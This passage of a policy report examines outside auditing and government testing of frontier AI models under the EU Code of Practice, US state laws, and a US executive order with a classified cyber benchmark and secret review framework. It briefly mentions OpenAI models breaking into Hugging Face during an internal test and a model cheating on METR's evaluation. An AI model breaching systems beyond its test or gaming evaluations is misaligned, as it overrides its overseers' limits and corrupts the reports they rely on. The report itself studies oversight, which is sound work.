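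Both exceptions could excuse models that need outside testing. To qualify as similarly safe, a model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the older model on simple benchmarks. A company that relied on an easy test, like the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied, could sincerely conclude that its new model was no more dangerous. The second exception matters most when good evaluators are scarce, as they are now. A company that offers poor terms may also have more trouble finding one.

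The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give some outside researchers free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue researchers who follow certain conditions, or suspend their accounts, for testing a model or publishing the results. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues called for in 2024, though each company still sets the criteria for who gets access.

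The AI Office receives the company's report on each model and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must explain which exception applied.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation without an excuse would lose its easiest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that the company's own testing fell short of the Act.

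The Commission does not seem to have announced any action to enforce these duties since August 2026, but this is weak evidence that it has been inactive, because the AI Office can ask a company for documents without announcing it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### One template, three states

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers in much the same way, following a template that began with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments each time it releases a new frontier model.

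The template requires developers to disclose outside testing but not to arrange it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the summary at release must state the extent to which they were involved. A developer could apparently meet the second requirement by writing that nobody outside was involved.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. California's duties began on 1 January 2026. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

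### What an Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

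The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty would not apply to a developer that achieved the same abilities with less computing, however dangerous its model was.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with only one of its sections. That section covers the framework, the reports at release, regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents are in a different section, so an auditor would not have to check whether a company had reported an incident on time. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the act.

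The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to run the model. An auditor could argue that the model is necessary material, but the company could reply that checking compliance requires only documents and interviews.

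Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a biology test, and its new model scores 55. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its own rule. The act does not clearly require the auditor to find out whether better elicitation would have raised the score to 70. The company could also raise its threshold to 80 percent the next year if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

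The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but they would not stop a developer from seeking out a lenient auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

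Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the same redactions in the copy they see, which is a serious weakness. The British MPs who asked Anthropic for METR's evidence could argue for seeing it in private, but the Illinois act seems to give developers a stronger case for refusing such a request. However, the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain one in some cases.

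Illinois can fine a company that fails to arrange the audit up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, far less than the EU can fine a provider that refuses access to a model. A developer could afford to defy the Illinois law, though the publicity might cost it more than the fine.

The act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no date for finishing the audit. Officials may have to wait until late 2028 or later for the first reports, and by then developers will have replaced the models they sell now.

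### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

The first, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must show and when they lose the designation. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety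 Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and the IVO's management and operations must be independent of the company. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found about any company's model.

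The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI model needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures what a model can do would probably not need to register.

According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final version mentions no such period. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and apply for a job with the client the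 next day, unless the agency treats that as a sign of impaired independence.

The two laws may become more useful in combination with the Illinois act, which requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not set up a way to test it. A Californian designation would be convenient evidence of competence. The timing is poor, however, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors the day California's criteria are due, a year before its register has to open.

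Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws. A bill could follow in early 2027.

### Bills that have not become law

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, singled out the audit proposal. OpenAI had previously supported state laws but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

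OpenAI has its own reasons to want a national rule. One audit is cheaper than several, and a large company can afford a new compliance duty more easily than a small competitor can. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI had already endorsed the states' common template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". These reasons don't make its support insincere, but a company's endorsement of audits in general is weak evidence of how strict an audit it would accept.

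In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives after a release has to reconstruct why the company thought the model was safe. If staff did not write down their doubts, the auditor may find only the arguments the company accepted.

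California's ASSURE Act (AB 1) would put outsiders inside the company much earlier. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced it on 7 December 2026. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it.

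The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The existing laws use revenue instead, so they exclude a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

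The bill's most important difference from the Illinois act is that the state would assign the evaluators. Like the random assignment of pollution auditors in Gujarat, this would stop companies from choosing who checks them. Embedded evaluators could also see problems such as the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. But evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may start to think like its staff, so the state would probably need to rotate them.

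The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about it. Officials could then act on an evaluator's findings, which few existing arrangements allow. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsoring the bill. The legislature has only just received it and may change it a great deal, as it did SB 813.

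### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that only auditors can check what companies claim about their own safety. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, says the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and gives government the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California will have to strengthen assessment. That seems right, since SB 53 requires companies to publish a lot but doesn't require any outsider to compare it with their internal records.

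Besides audits, safety institutes test models, although those in Britain and the United States need the companies' consent. Employees can report wrongdoing, and researchers can examine products on public sale but nothing else. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports only because Anthropic let it. An Illinois auditor will have a right to make that comparison at every large developer, including those that would not have agreed to it voluntarily.

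Opponents worry that audits will become box-ticking. They have some reason to under the Illinois act, because a company writes its own framework and the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed it. The state could instead write the safety rules itself, but they could be out of date within months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

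Auditing a company against its own promises is a reasonable compromise for now, because it catches broken promises without writing the details into law. To catch promises that were too weak to begin with, officials would also need an independent test of the model, as the EU's Code provides. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports the idea that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise, but warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

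The lack of agreed standards is also an argument for waiting. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. It predicted that a register without standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for AI safety. Still, standards in a new field usually develop through practice, so waiting for them before anyone conducts an audit could take much longer than the year or more California has given itself to work on them.

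A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem for judging technical tests than for checking compliance with procedures. If ten developers each needed an annual audit that took five people three months, the audits would require the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff. Accounting firms could supply many of them, since they know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. AB 1405 makes this easier by exempting licensed accountants from some of its requirements. But few accountants could tell whether a biology test was too easy, and conflict-of-interest rules would disqualify some of the people who could.

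Even the audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more would take a tiny share of the largest developers' revenue, so cost is a weak objection to auditing them. Cost could matter more to auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors had to cover the lower figure through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford that, but a small non-profit that specializes in virology might not be able to.

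The hardest dispute in California was about what a company should get in return for an audit. As the law firm Pillsbury described it in 2025, the first version of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have given developers an affirmative defence against some civil claims. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. If a criminal had used a certified model to hurt people, the certification might have defeated the victims' lawsuit against the developer.

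Such protection would give companies a strong reason to volunteer for an assessment, and without it few may hire an IVO. But it would also make a certificate so valuable that companies would look for the IVO most willing to grant one. If an IVO made a mistake, the people harmed as a result would bear the losses.

The legislature dropped the defence. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later draft that would have created a state commission with one set of standards for legal compliance and a more demanding set for advanced safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done under a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore give an audit more or less weight depending on how careful it was.

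Audits can also create legal risks for the companies being audited. Cooley warns developers that an audit report may guide regulators to unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice, and may be used as evidence in court. Finding those gaps is officials' main reason to require an audit. But the legal risks give companies an incentive to redact heavily and to write down less for an auditor to find. Cooley also advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, applies to their audits.

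## What becomes of outside evidence when government testing is secret?

New state laws will require AI companies to publish more about their safety work. But in 2026 the US federal government began publishing less about its own tests and refused to release its rules for reviewing the most capable models.

### From agreements to a classified benchmark

The US AI Safety Institute first got access to unreleased models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its successor, CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that all five companies agreed to supply models with few or no safeguards.

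The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute published some results anyway, including those of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluation it conducted jointly with Britain, but NIST had held back its report on the Arlington red-teaming exercise. Officials could stop publishing results without breaking an agreement.

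On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic spying, decides which models qualify.

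The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, which would get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* also cites Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who argues that the program is not fully voluntary because the NSA can still designate a model whose developer refuses to hand it over.

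The classified benchmark covers only hacking. Secrecy about other dangers comes from a separate instruction. A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story.

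In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House's cyber and science directors that CAISI be allowed to publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's research helps the developers of both models and benchmarks, and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

The pause was not total. NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August. The instruction may therefore have applied mainly to American models. There is a fair reason for this difference, since anyone can download the Chinese models and test them. But it leaves the public with recent government findings about Chinese models and few or none about the American models that most Americans use.

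### The framework and the lawsuit

A White House official said on 3 August that the AI framework was finished, and staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, which left researchers and allied governments unsure what the framework contained. When asked about its contents, the official said they were unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

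That remark appears in the *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed against four federal agencies on 1 September. On 7 August it had filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few names, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, shows. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

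| What the government withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Confidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

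The first row is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because the national security exemption applies only to classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework after someone requested it, which agencies can sometimes do. No ruling on the government's grounds seems to have appeared by early November.

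The index's messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July, but the index lists none, and researchers who want to report a flaw there still have no published terms.

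In November, the Associated Press reported that the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had become less independent of the White House. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

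Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The sources were anonymous, and none named a result that anyone had changed. Still, when the centre published its findings, outsiders could check for interference by comparing them with other evaluators' results on the same model, which they can't do with secret findings.

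### Asking companies to keep Britain waiting

In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American reviews were finished, then dropped the request after 17 days. The request may have been an application of the framework. The order gives the US government its 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with "other trusted partners", and an allied institute could count as one. But Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government would qualify, and Britain did not respond to its questions. Because the framework's text is withheld, nobody outside the process can tell whether the request followed a rule, stretched one or was unrelated to the framework, or whether the White House could make it again under the existing rules.

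The framework could reduce private evaluators' time in the same way. The EU's Code considers four weeks appropriate for most evaluations, so if private evaluators could start only after a 30-day government review, a developer would need about 58 days before release. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the cut in the review from 90 days to 30 because it would let companies take part without delaying releases. Companies in a hurry would probably give outside evaluators less time.

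This does not seem to have happened everywhere. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and UK AISI later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Either the framework allows outside testing during the government's review, or Anthropic found time for both.

### What outsiders lose

An evaluator learns a lot from someone else's result on the same model. Suppose a non-profit reports that an AI agent completed two of ten simulated network attacks, and the NSA, with a better harness and a larger token budget, gets it to complete six. If the NSA published its score and budget, the non-profit would know that its own test was too weak. If the NSA keeps both secret, the non-profit may go on publishing reassuring results, and companies and foreign governments may rely on them. Only American officials would know that the agent can complete more of the attacks.

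The overlap between two separate lists of flaws also helps to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, but the estimate requires both lists. Only the government can make it, because outsiders publish their findings while the government keeps its own secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outside evaluators to decide what to work on. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and others published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure, or whether the fixes that companies were developing duplicate or conflict with federal requirements. It had reason to stress the harm because it was arguing for urgent disclosure, but its point is sound. A small team might spend six months building a test that the NSA already has instead of one that the NSA lacks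 and would have paid for.

Contributors also cannot tell whether anyone used their work. The Belfer Center counted the adverse findings that policymakers had taken up, but it could include only uses that left a public trace. If the NSA had built ten more of those findings into its benchmark, the count would have been the same. An evaluator asking a foundation to fund more cyber tests could not cite those uses as evidence that its earlier work had been useful.

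Only one provision of the order allows for disclosure to outsiders. It directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An official could use that provision to brief METR or a university team in confidence. But the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate, and it gives researchers no right to ask.

Secrecy also hurts the government, because nobody outside can correct its mistakes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar problem, one scoring rule could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the specialists most likely to notice would never see the rule. The agencies involved are also short of people. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps set up the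 benchmark, has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could challenge the government because it had the report on which the order was based and could test older models against it. If the evidence had been a score on a classified test, Anthropic and the security leaders who objected would have had little basis for their arguments.

### The case for secrecy

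The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which model to use and what to use it for. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models to pass. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so a benchmark built by its staff might reveal methods the agency uses or weaknesses it has not reported. Foreign intelligence agencies would like to know how advanced American models are and which abilities worry US officials most.

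The list of trusted partners is also sensitive. In its October letter, the government said the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. If the list were public, thieves would know which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool.

These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. The order already made its outline public, and an unknown number of companies have read the full text. In its letter, the government says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That may be true of some passages, since Axios expected the framework to cover cybersecurity and insider risk. But it is unlikely to be true of all seven pages, and officials could probably release at least a paragraph about who may apply and how long a review lasts.

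Secrecy also creates a risk of favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points out that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. There is no public evidence that it chose trusted partners as a favour. But while the criteria are secret, a company that officials turned down cannot show that it met them.

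Britain faces many of the same attackers as the United States and publishes much more. UK AISI has released its findings on Claude Mythos, its research on monitoring AI systems and its own errors, such as the misconfigured hacking exercise. Other evaluators can learn from that mistake, but they would not find out about a similar one in the NSA's benchmark.

UK AISI withholds the details of attacks, and some of its contractors' work, such as Faculty's study of closed models' defences, seems to have stayed private. It also depends on companies' goodwill for access, which may make it cautious about embarrassing them. But its practice shows that a government can publish scores, methods and general weaknesses while withholding the parts an attacker could use. American officials could do the same with most of CAISI's reviews, though perhaps not with a benchmark built by an intelligence agency.

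### Letting cleared outsiders check the benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes adding outside scrutiny without making the benchmark public. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

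Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that outside assessors have tested.

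The centres would avoid the financial conflict that most private evaluators have. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. Scale AI, by contrast, was selling training data to developers when the US institute authorised it to test models in 2025. But the centres depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so those centres would be checking their sponsor's work. They might report a broken task more readily than a threshold that suits the department's interests.

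Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time may be the bigger problem, because a centre that repeated the tests on every model would have to fit its work into the same 30 days as the government's. A centre could more easily check the benchmark itself once or twice a year for broken tasks, leaked questions and weak harnesses, and then recheck only the models that score close to the threshold.

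These checks would make the government's decisions more reliable, but METR or a university team would learn nothing from them, because the assessors' reports would presumably be classified too. Liu also recommends that NIST consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would help outsiders more, because a hospital network or an open-source software project could see whether it qualifies. An evaluator could too, if the criteria listed testing as a function that justifies early access. The government's reasons for secrecy hardly apply to these criteria, since publishing them would not reveal partners' names or test questions.
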